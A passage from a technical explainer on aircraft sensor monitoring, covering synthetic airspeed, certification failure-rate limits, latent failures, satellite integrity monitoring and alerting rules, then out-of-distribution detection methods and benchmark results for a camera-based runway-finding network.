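A source that works on a different principle from the others is less likely to fail for the same reason. Analytical redundancy compares a measured value with one calculated from other sensors and a model of the aircraft. Synthetic airspeed is an example of such a calculated value.

In steady, level flight, lift roughly equals the aircraft's weight W. Lift equals q × S × C, where q is the dynamic pressure that a pitot system measures, S is the wing area and C is the lift coefficient. A flight model gives C for each angle of attack. So q ≈ W/(S × C), and the computer can estimate airspeed from weight and angle of attack.

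For a 200-tonne aircraft with a 360 m² wing and a lift coefficient of 0.5, the dynamic pressure q is about 10,900 pascals, or an indicated airspeed of roughly 259 knots. If a vane reads 1° too high and the model therefore gives a coefficient of 0.6, the calculated airspeed falls to about 237 knots. On the A330, 1° of angle of attack corresponds to about 25 knots in cruise but only 5 on take-off or approach. This difference is consistent with the design of the A350, which calculates backup speed from angle of attack and weight at low Mach numbers, and from pressure sensors in the engines at high ones.

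The lift equation can also be used to check the angle-of-attack vanes. Airspeed and weight determine the lift coefficient, which in turn gives the expected angle of attack. On the 2014 flight, this estimate could have shown that the two agreeing vanes were wrong and the rejected one was right.

An accident on 28 May 2023 tested the A350's extra sources. After an A350 left Osaka with 323 people on board, its radome, the cover over the radar in the nose, collapsed at about 30,000 feet and disturbed the air reaching several probes at once. BEA found that the flight controls changed between normal and alternate law several times as the computers rejected sources and accepted them again. The autopilot remained available until the crew saw sudden drops in the displayed speeds as the flaps extended, disconnected it and landed safely.

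The backup speed that the crew selected came from the engines and was reliable only while the fans turned at 40% or more of their reference speed, so one pilot had to watch the engines. The angle-of-attack version depends on probes at the front of the aircraft, so pitot icing does not affect it, but damage to the nose might.

Another form of analytical redundancy compares airspeed with ground speed, since the difference between them is the wind. An A330 at 35,000 feet with a true airspeed of 461 knots and a 30-knot headwind has a ground speed of 431 knots. If ice reduces the calculated true airspeed to 182 knots, the inferred wind becomes a 249-knot tailwind. Real wind doesn't change by 279 knots within seconds, so the comparison would reveal the fault even if all three probes agreed. A slow blockage would be harder to detect, because a gradual error looks like a gradual change in the wind.

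Lopes and colleagues reviewed more than 40 papers on air data faults, and about 80% of them proposed virtual sensors, which estimate a value in this way. Methods based only on motion are simple but cannot easily tell a static pressure fault from a total pressure fault. Methods that also model the forces can separate the two faults, but they need lift and drag data, which vary with the flaps and other control surfaces. Turbulence and strong winds cause errors in both kinds of method, so a tight tolerance produces false alarms.

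Certified aircraft still rely mainly on consistency tests, cross-checks and built-in tests, according to EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems*. It summarizes a research project that Airbus and TU Delft ran from 2022 to 2024 to find ways to handle several sensors that fail together but still agree with each other. One condition was that any new monitor should not make the aircraft lose its normal control law more often than it does now.

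### One camera and one network

The runway finder that Dario and colleagues built has one camera and one network, so a monitor has no second value to compare. An identical second camera would be exposed to the same fog and glare.

The closest equivalent to synthetic airspeed is a calculated runway position. A computer can work out where the runway should appear in the image from satellite navigation, inertial attitude and the runway's surveyed coordinates. Since a small error in the image can shift the computed aircraft position by hundreds of metres, even a satellite position accurate to tens of metres would be a useful check. Fog does not affect the satellite position. But if the camera is meant to allow landing without satellite navigation, this check is unavailable when the aircraft needs the camera.

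Inertial data could fill part of that gap. Over a few seconds, they can be used to predict how the runway should move through successive images, and a detection that jumped to a taxiway would not match the prediction. A network that had followed the taxiway from the start could still pass this check, much as a constant sensor offset passes a rate check.

Developers can also train several networks, called an ensemble, for the same task and compare their outputs. The members often share a design and training images, and differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they process the images. Taking the median of three outputs removes an occasional error by one network. However, all three use the same camera image, much as if three ADIRUs shared one pitot probe. Any mislabelled images or missing kinds of scene in the training data also affect all three.

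The runway finder had an error rate of about 20% on 2,212 test images. If a second network had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first's, both would fail on 4% of the images, or about 88. But if half the images showed distant runways, each network might fail on 35% of those and 5% of the rest. Each network's overall error rate would still be 20%, but even with independent errors within each group, both would fail on 6.25% of the images, or about 138. The number of shared failures would rise without a common flaw in the networks, because some images are harder for both.

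The effect grows when errors are rare and concentrated. Suppose a type of glare occurs on one landing in 1,000 and makes each network fail 10% of the time, and the networks never fail otherwise. Each network then fails on one landing in 10,000. If these failures were independent, both networks would fail together on one landing in 100 million. They actually fail together on one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often.

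An ensemble trained on the same data therefore shouldn't count as independent channels in a reliability calculation. Disagreement between its members still shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, as it was with the frozen vanes. Training the members on separately collected images, or giving them different types of camera, would remove some of the shared causes of error, although dense fog would still be hard for any visible-light camera.

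Engineers can at least measure how often two networks fail together, because networks fail far more often than pitot probes do. If the networks fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, engineers can estimate how much of the failure rate is shared and include that in the calculation. The estimate holds only for the conditions in the test images, and a team that overlooked wet-runway glare when collecting training images may well have overlooked it in the test images too.

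## The failure rates that certification sets for a monitor

How often a monitor may fail depends on what its failure would do to the aircraft. For large aeroplanes, rule 25.1309 makes this link in both the US regulations and the European ones (EASA's CS-25). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes an accepted way to comply in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

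### Severity classes and probability limits

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all airspeed displays, whatever the cause. The manufacturer assigns each condition a severity class, which sets its highest acceptable average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
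| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their tasks properly, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA has harmonised these terms with EASA's guidance. Sassofia (2024), a training company, lists the same European limits for major and hazardous conditions.

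The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde. British officials assumed about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each one a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

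The limits are approximate because engineers rarely know component failure rates precisely. The FAA accepts up to twice the limit for a major condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one.

For functions that matter only in one phase of flight, the manufacturer calculates the failure probability per flight and compares it with the hourly limit as if the flight had lasted one hour. If a runway finder works only for the last two minutes of a ten-hour flight, its failure probability isn't divided by ten. A limit of 10⁻⁷ would allow one hazardous error in ten million landings.

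### Random failures and design errors

Probability limits suit failures that happen at random and at a rate engineers can estimate, such as a broken wire, but not design errors. The angle-of-attack algorithm that pitched Qantas flight 72 down had the same flaw on every flight. That flaw could take effect without any part of the flight control computers breaking, so a table of component failure rates could not have predicted it.

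Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. Complex systems have too many possible states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead, in which developers define all the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The more severe the effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be.

Some requirements apply no matter how small the calculated probability of failure is. No single failure may be catastrophic, and multiple failures count as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. The two vanes that froze after one rinse before the Perpignan crash would therefore count as one failure. A common cause also may not disable both a component and the safeguard that contains its failure, which matters when a monitor shares a processor or power supply with the function it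 checks.

### Undetected wrong data and lost data

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure condition and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of two independent failures if both must occur, and add them if either is enough.

A monitor appears in two of these fault trees. In the tree for undetected wrong data, the sensor fails and the monitor misses the fault. In the tree for lost data, the monitor rejects the sensor, either correctly or because of a false alarm. Lost data is usually less severe, because pilots who know a value is missing can respond.

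Suppose a sensor develops a fault once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the manufacturer classes undetected wrong data as hazardous, which limits its rate to 10⁻⁷ per hour. Without a monitor, the sensor exceeds this limit by a factor of 1,000. If the monitor misses a fraction m of the faults, the rate of undetected wrong data is 10⁻⁴ × m per hour, so m can be at most 10⁻³. The monitor must catch at least 999 faults in 1,000, and the manufacturer needs evidence for that figure, usually starting from a list of the ways the sensor can fail.

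If losing the data is a major condition, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour. One sensor can't meet it even with a perfect monitor, because correctly detected faults already cause a loss once in 10,000 hours. The aircraft therefore needs a second channel. If a rejected channel stays rejected for the rest of a ten-hour flight, the probability of losing both to independent faults is (10⁻³)², or 10⁻⁶ per flight. That is 10⁻⁷ per hour, well inside the limit.

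False alarms use up this margin. If each monitor also rejects a healthy channel once in 500 hours, the rate of losing both channels rises to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is over the limit. This figure assumes that the false alarms are independent. A gust that triggers both monitors removes both channels at once, so one such event in 100,000 hours would reach the limit by itself.

Classifying lost data as less severe than wrong data also relies on the pilots responding correctly. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. A manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly if they can recognise the indications and the required actions don't overload them. On Air France flight 447, the computers detected the faulty airspeeds and disconnected the autopilot, but the pilots did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed. A false alarm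 can require the same response from a crew as a real fault, so its severity depends on the same assumption.

When a protective system guards against an event rather than a sensor fault, the calculation needs the probability of that event. The FAA lists two figures for the probability that a flight will require a stall warning: 10⁻² per flight, from in-service observation, and 4 × 10⁻⁶, from a Netherlands Aerospace Centre report. If the limit for an unwarned approach to a stall were 10⁻⁹ per flight, the first figure would let the warning fail on one flight in ten million, and the second on one in 4,000.

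An out-of-distribution detector also guards against events, so its designers would need to know how often dangerous inputs occur. They usually could not treat bad weather as rare, because the FAA expects them to assign a probability of 1 to conditions the aircraft is designed to meet, such as flight in cloud.

### A monitor that has already failed

The calculation for m assumed that the monitor was working when the sensor failed. But a monitor can break without any sign, which engineers call a latent or dormant failure. The monitor then misses every sensor fault until a test reveals the failure.

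If the monitor fails at a rate of λ per hour and a test checks it every T hours, the probability that it has failed by the end of the interval is about λT. The rate of undetected wrong data is then about 10⁻⁴ × (m + λT). In the table below, the monitor misses one fault in 2,000 when it works (m = 5 × 10⁻⁴) and fails once in 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵).

| Time between tests | Probability that the monitor has failed | Undetected wrong data per hour |
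|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (every flight) | 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 hours | 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻² | About 10⁻⁶ |
| No test in 50,000 hours | 0.39 | About 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

These rates apply at the end of each interval. The average over an interval is lower because the monitor is less likely to have failed soon after a test. Testing every 100 hours would be within the FAA's tolerance, but testing every 1,000 hours would not. After 50,000 hours without a test, the monitor would reduce the rate of undetected wrong data by less than a factor of three. Testing helps only with failures the test can detect. If a monitor's self-test checks its memory but not its input wiring, a broken wire stays hidden however often the test runs.

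The FAA also limits dormant failures directly when they could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must first eliminate them as far as practical. For each one that remains, it can either keep λT to 1/1,000 or less or show that the failure would stay hidden for no more than one flight. The FAA prefers automatic checks, such as a self-test at power-up, to maintenance inspections at long intervals.

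An extra limit applies when just two failures can cause a catastrophic condition and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. Once the hidden failure has happened, the other must have a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. The sensor in this example fails at about ten times that rate, so it would not meet the limit.

An FAA example shows that a low product of two failure probabilities doesn't by itself make a design compliant. A hidden failure with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour goes unchecked for 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches 4 in 1,000. The other failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. The product of the two probabilities is 10⁻⁹, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure is too likely.

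Losing a failure warning is itself a failure condition, which the FAA expects manufacturers to class as major unless they can show otherwise.

### Integrity monitoring in satellite receivers

Satellite navigation has a monitor whose designers set the rates of both kinds of error in advance. A receiver measures its distance to several satellites and needs four of them to work out its position, because it must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Any extra satellites provide a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *MSO-C129b*, a US military order modelled on a civil standard, requires RAIM in receivers that also do the navigation.

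One common version of the test has four steps:

1. The receiver calculates the position that best fits all the measured distances.
2. For each satellite, it subtracts the distance implied by that position from the measured distance. The difference is the residual.
3. It divides each residual by the standard deviation σ of a healthy measurement, squares the results, and adds them up.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, it declares a fault.

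If all the satellites are healthy and their errors are independent and Gaussian, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of satellites. With six satellites, the probability that the sum exceeds a threshold H by chance is e^(−H/2), so a threshold of 23 gives one false alarm in 100,000 tests. As *Optimal Fault Detection and Exclusion Applied in GNSS Positioning* explains, designers derive the test from the permitted probabilities of a false alert and a missed detection.

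Noise affects how large a position error the test could miss. Without noise, the test would detect any fault that pushed the square root of the sum past 4.8, the square root of 23. Noise can hide a larger fault, so for the test to miss a fault only once in 1,000 times, the fault must be large enough to push the root to about 7.8 on its own.

The same fault also moves the calculated position, by an amount that depends on where the satellites are in the sky. Suppose σ is 5 metres and, for the worst-placed satellite, each unit of the root corresponds to a position error of ten times σ. The protection level, which is the largest error that the test could miss more than once in 1,000 times, is then 7.8 × 10 × 5, or 390 metres.

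The receiver compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest position error acceptable for the current operation. The website SatSleuth lists typical limits of 0.3 to 1 nautical mile for an approach without precise vertical guidance. The lower limit is about 556 metres, so a protection level of 390 metres would be acceptable. If a satellite dropped below the horizon and the protection level doubled to 780 metres, the receiver would have to warn the crew that it could no longer confirm that its position was accurate enough, even though nothing had failed. A range check on airspeed gives no warning when it becomes unable to detect a fault.

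SatSleuth lists typical values for the monitor of a 99.9% detection rate and 0.00001 to 0.0003 false alarms per hour. These values are an older guide to what designers used. The binding limits are in DO-229, the performance standard for airborne receivers. The assumed rate of faulty GPS signals in the same list is between one per 10,000 hours and one per 100,000 hours. At the higher rate, missing one fault in 1,000 gives 10⁻⁷ undetected faults per hour, as in the sensor example.

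For approaches, international standards also limit how often guidance may disappear unexpectedly. *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1*, a technical description of a more advanced form of RAIM, gives a limit of 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds and reserves part of it for false alerts. Over an hour, that would be about 2 × 10⁻³, far looser than 10⁻⁷. A crew that loses guidance on approach can climb away, but a crew following a wrong position may not know anything is wrong.

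A receiver can sometimes avoid the loss by excluding the satellite it suspects and continuing with the rest. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) describes the risk that the receiver excludes the wrong satellite and keeps the faulty one. The A321's computers made the same kind of error with its angle-of-attack vanes near Bilbao.

The method works because engineers have a statistical model of healthy distance measurements and can calculate how an error in one of them shifts the calculated position. Neither is available for the runway finder. Its designers can measure how a detector scores a set of test images, but no geometric formula converts a high score into how many pixels the network has misplaced the runway by.

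### False and nuisance alerts

A monitor that alerts the pilots must also meet the rule on flight crew alerting. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) gives the US text, which has been in force since January 2011. EASA's *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (2011) described the proposed European version as fully harmonised with it.

The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of unwanted alert. False alerts, such as the stall warnings on Qantas flight 72, come from a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. Nuisance alerts come from a system that is working as designed, but they are inappropriate in the circumstances. An example is an OOD detector's warning about fog that the runway finder can handle.

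The FAA rule sets no numerical limit for either kind. It requires designers to minimise their effects and to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. If a failed alerting system interferes with flying the aircraft, the crew must be able to silence it, but not with a control they could operate by accident or habit. The display must then show clearly that the alert is suppressed. Pulling a circuit breaker is not an acceptable primary means of silencing an alert.

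The reason, according to the FAA guidance, is that crews who get frequent false or nuisance alerts lose confidence in the system and may ignore a real one. For the sensor in the earlier example, ten in 11 alerts would be genuine at a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but only one in 11 at 10⁻³ per hour.

Designers can also inhibit an alert during a phase of flight, such as take-off, when responding to it could be more dangerous than not knowing about the fault. The manufacturer then has to show by analysis and tests that delaying or suppressing the alert does not make the aircraft less safe. If only the pilots can act on the fault, the safety assessment has to count an inhibited alert as a missed detection, because it has the same effect.

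## How out-of-distribution detectors work

The designers of an OOD detector have no ready-made statistical model of normal camera images, so they have to derive one from the training data. They choose a formula that turns each input into a single number, called the score, and a threshold past which the detector rejects the input. The score can be based on the network's output, its internal values, the error in reconstructing the input, or a separate model of what inputs look like.

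Researchers developed most of these scores for classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Having only one answer per image makes a classifier simpler to monitor than an object detector such as the runway finder.

### Scores from a classifier's output

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

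pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The oldest common detector rejects the image if the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established it as the baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The method works because classifiers tend to spread probability more evenly across classes when an image is unlike those in training.

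A network's top probability can be badly misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. A detector that used this probability as its score still worked fairly well, because correctly classified digits usually scored even higher. When one such digit and one noise image were picked at random, the digit had the higher score 90% of the time.

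Softmax also discards information, because its output depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier sorts aerial images into runways, taxiways and roads. One image gives logits of 8, 2 and 1, and another gives 3, −3 and −4. The top probability is 99.7% for both, but every logit for the second image is five lower, which may mean that the image matches none of the classes well.

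The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps that information:

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The score S, which is the negative of the energy, is about 8 for the first image and 3 for the second, so a threshold of 5 would reject only the second. Its weakness is that the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so the loss does not require unfamiliar images to have a low S. Whether they do depends on the network.

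### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

To set a threshold, designers score normal images that they kept out of training. If they have 1,000 of these and choose a threshold that rejects the 50 most unusual, the false alarm rate is 5%. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) set thresholds this way on 48,365 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

Designers can set a detector's threshold using only familiar images, so they can fix the false alarm rate in advance, at least for inputs like the ones they used. Unlike the designers of a satellite integrity monitor, they cannot fix the missed detection rate in advance, because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs the detector encounters.

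Most papers report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The name can mislead avionics engineers, who usually use "positive" to mean a detected fault. In most of this research, a positive is a normal input, which the detector should accept.

| Term in OOD research | What happened | Monitor term |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | Accepted a normal input | Correct acceptance |
| False negative | Rejected a normal input | False alarm |
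| False positive | Accepted an OOD input | Missed detection |
| True negative | Rejected an OOD input | Correct detection |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. In monitor terms, it is the missed detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate. A detector with an FPR95 of 2% misses 2% of the OOD inputs in the test and rejects 5% of the normal ones. Mistaking the 2% for the false alarm rate would understate that rate by a factor of 2.5. Some papers treat OOD inputs as the positives, which changes what FPR95 means, so the definition is worth checking in each paper.

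The other common metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the detector scores a random normal input as more normal than a random OOD input. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would reject half of all normal inputs, so it can hide differences at the threshold that matters. On two of the image sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues used, the best AUROC for the same network was 0.83 and 0.84, but the best FPR95 was 48% on one set and 65% on the other.

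### Distances between feature vectors

An image classifier's second-to-last layer produces a feature vector, z, which is a list of often 1,000 or so numbers that summarises the image. Images of the same class tend to have similar feature vectors, so designers can measure how far a new image's vector lies from those of the training images.

Lee and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018, using the Mahalanobis distance. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) give the formula in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*:

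D(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The detector rejects the image if the distance to the nearest class average is too large.

Using the covariance lets the detector flag unusual combinations of feature values. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An image with both features 2 above the class average has a distance of about 4, while an image with one feature 2 above and the other 2 below has a distance of 80. A range check on each feature would treat the two images alike.

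The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance for every class, which may not be true of real features. The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ also gives the most weight to directions in which the training data barely vary. Variance in these directions is hard to estimate, so Barkley and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to limit the directions' effect.

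Two later changes address other weaknesses. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, which reduces the influence of features that don't distinguish the classes. According to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), this helps most with inputs that are close to the training classes. Mahalanobis++ (2025) scales all feature vectors to the same length before fitting the Gaussians.

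These details can greatly affect how many OOD images a detector misses. With DINOv3-7B, a very large pretrained network, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the original Mahalanobis distance missed 93% of their OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate. Mahalanobis++ missed 75%, and a version with both changes missed 64%.

Nearest-neighbour detectors don't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. They measure the distance from an image's feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors, and reject the image if that distance is too large. The onboard system has to store the training vectors and search them for every image.

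Rare but legitimate inputs are also a problem because they have few neighbours. If k is 50 and the training set contains only 30 images of steep approaches, the 50th neighbour of a new steep approach must be an image of something else, so the detector may reject a scene that the network was trained for. A smaller k would help, but it would also make the detector more likely to accept an input that resembles a few odd training images. On the images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, the nearest-neighbour detector did worse than the 2016 softmax baseline with seven of the eight networks they tested.

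### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from that list. Designers train it only on normal images and use the size of its mistakes as the score:

R(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the original image and x̂ the rebuilt one. A network that has learned to compress clear pictures of runways should do badly on other pictures. The method needs no class labels, and it can be independent of the network it protects. A variant, which Dario and colleagues mention in their survey of monitors, looks for outliers in the compressed list instead.

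It is difficult to choose how much an autoencoder should compress an image. If the compressed list of numbers is too long, the autoencoder can rebuild almost anything, including images unlike its training data. If the list is too short, the autoencoder rebuilds even normal images badly, and small but important details may vanish from both normal and unusual images. A distant runway contributes very little to the total error of a large image, so replacing it with something else might barely change the score.

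In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a reconstruction module to their classifiers, which beat their baseline on only some tasks. Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. One of them, LMD, hides parts of an image and has the model fill them in. In results that Barkley and colleagues reproduce, LMD almost perfectly distinguished CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, from photographs of house numbers (AUROC 0.99), but did little better than guessing when the unfamiliar images were celebrity faces (0.56).

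### Likelihood and why it can mislead

A generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves. Some can calculate a probability density p(x), or likelihood, for any image. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) describes the obvious detector, which accepts an image if log p(x) exceeds a threshold ε. This seems to follow from the definition of OOD, since an image from a different distribution ought to be improbable under the learned one.

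Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that detecting unfamiliar inputs by their low likelihood can fail completely. They trained the Glow model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number images. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. A lower number means a more likely image, so the model rated the unfamiliar images as more likely. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the difference of 1.07 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image.

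Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models didn't help. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because the house-number images had higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images throughout training. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two sets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around that average. A simple Gaussian shows why this raises the likelihood. If a model has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average log density of data with the same mean and a variance of s² is

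−½ log(2π) − s²/2

The expected log density rises as the data's variance, s², falls. Data with a variance of 0.8 score 0.1 higher per dimension than the training data, or about 307 higher over 3,072 dimensions. The model therefore gives these data a much higher density than the data it was fitted to.

Greying the images, which moves every pixel towards the middle of its range, raised the likelihood of both sets, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. Fog also reduces contrast, so a likelihood detector for the runway finder might rate a foggy image as more normal than a clear one.

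Another explanation is that a region of high density can contain very little probability. In a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 units away from it, in a shell called the typical set. The region near the centre is so small that it contains almost no probability. An image can therefore have a higher density than any training image and still be unlike all of them.

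One remedy is to reject images whose likelihood is too high or too low. Barkley and colleagues reproduce results in which such a test reached an AUROC of 0.87 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers, but only 0.55 for distinguishing it from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with 100 different classes.

Reversing the rule would not work either. A diffusion model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.09 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, so it ranked 91% of pairs the wrong way round. But a model trained on celebrity faces ranked faces above CIFAR-10 images in 81% of pairs, and the reversed rule would get those pairs wrong.

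Researchers still disagree about why generative models can assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to images like their training data. *Resultant* (2024) lists several proposed explanations, including the typical set, the variety within each dataset, the curvature of the model, and the complexity of the images, and calls the problem unresolved. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that the model puts high density on regions too thin to hold much probability. Its detector therefore accepts an image only if the likelihood is high and the surrounding region has enough dimensions to contain a meaningful share of the data.

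Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected order by distorting each image before the model scores it. The distortion is stronger for images that are less similar to a stored set of normal images. The method works even if the model receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. This suggests that much of the detection comes from measuring each image's distance from the stored images rather than from the likelihood.

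### Near and far inputs

Covariate shift changes how a familiar scene looks, as fog does, and semantic shift introduces new content. Researchers also divide OOD inputs by how close they are to the training classes. For a classifier of runways, taxiways and roads, a railway line would be a near OOD input and a photograph of a kitchen a far one. Researchers have not agreed on a distance that separates near from far, so benchmark designers assign whole datasets to one group or the other.

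The two distinctions overlap. In OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, near OOD sets mainly involve semantic shift, while far sets also involve a stronger covariate shift. This makes far sets easier to detect, because when normal and unfamiliar images come from different collections, a detector can separate them by camera, lighting or image processing instead of content.

Semantic benchmarks test detectors on images of things outside the classifier's classes. The classifier always misclassifies these images, so a detector is always correct to reject them. This isn't true of every unusual input, since a network may still find a runway in fog.

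The softmax baseline usually misses more near out-of-distribution (OOD) images than far ones, but not always. The 2026 paper *AOE* reports the baseline's results on OpenOOD. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the baseline missed 48% of near OOD images and 32% of far ones at a 5% false alarm rate. For one trained on CIFAR-100, it missed 55% of near images and 59% of far ones.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built an especially difficult near set from mislabelled ImageNet images. Other researchers had recently relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and assigned none of its 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Rozumnyi's annotators kept the 655 that they could confidently identify as something outside those classes, such as an aquarium fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. These come from the same collection as the normal images, so a detector can't rely on differences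 in how people gathered the images.

### Results with large pretrained networks

The largest recent improvements have come from both better networks and better scores. Researchers now take a network already trained on a huge image collection, freeze its parameters, and apply a simple detector to its features.

Barkley and colleagues did this with three sizes of DINOv3, a family of vision models trained without labels. They used one Mahalanobis distance for the whole training set, so the detector needed no class labels either. On the easy comparison of CIFAR-10 with house numbers, even the smallest model had an AUROC of 0.997. Model size mattered much more on near OOD sets. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.86 with the smallest model to 0.97 with the largest. With 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data, it rose from 0.71 to 0.87 on SSB-hard and from 0.70 to 0.91 on NINCO,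 which are both near sets.

Further training on labelled data, which earlier researchers argued was necessary for good near OOD detection, may no longer be needed and can do harm. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2, the previous generation, beat the other pretrained models in its comparison without any adjustment, and that further training on ImageNet worsened DINOv2's results on three of four OOD sets.

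Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight networks. The table gives the share of OOD images missed at a 5% false alarm rate for three of those networks, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the normal data. ResNet50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet, while EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B were first trained on much larger datasets. Each figure is for the best detector for that network and OOD set.

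| OOD images | Near or far | ResNet50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B | Best detector on EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | Far | 31.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% | ViM |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Far | 44.9% | 5.8% | 8.6% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Textures | Far | 33.7% | 21.2% | 22.4% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Places | Far | 64.9% | 25.3% | 17.8% | NNGuide |
| NINCO | Near | 59.4% | 16.9% | 18.1% | Mahalanobis++ |
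| SSB-hard | Near | 73.1% | 33.1% | 51.4% | ViM |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% | Mahalanobis++ |

Some of these misses are errors in the test sets. Several of the older sets contain objects that belong to ImageNet classes, and accepting them counts as a miss. On small samples that other researchers had cleaned by hand, EVA02-L missed 9.7% of textures, 9.2% of places and 24% of SSB-hard. The Fi-ImageNet-1k set is clean but small, so its figures have a margin of error of up to about 4 percentage points.

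The figures are also optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector after seeing the results. The designer of an aircraft monitor would have to choose a detector before knowing which unfamiliar inputs would appear.

### How the ranking changes

Choosing a detector is difficult because none performs best in every test. ViM and NNGuide, which combine features with logits, each did best on some of the sets in the table. On the hardest set, a modified energy score called ReAct was the worst of the 21 detectors with the ResNet50 model, missing 97% of the images. With EVA02-L it missed 67%, within two percentage points of the best detector.

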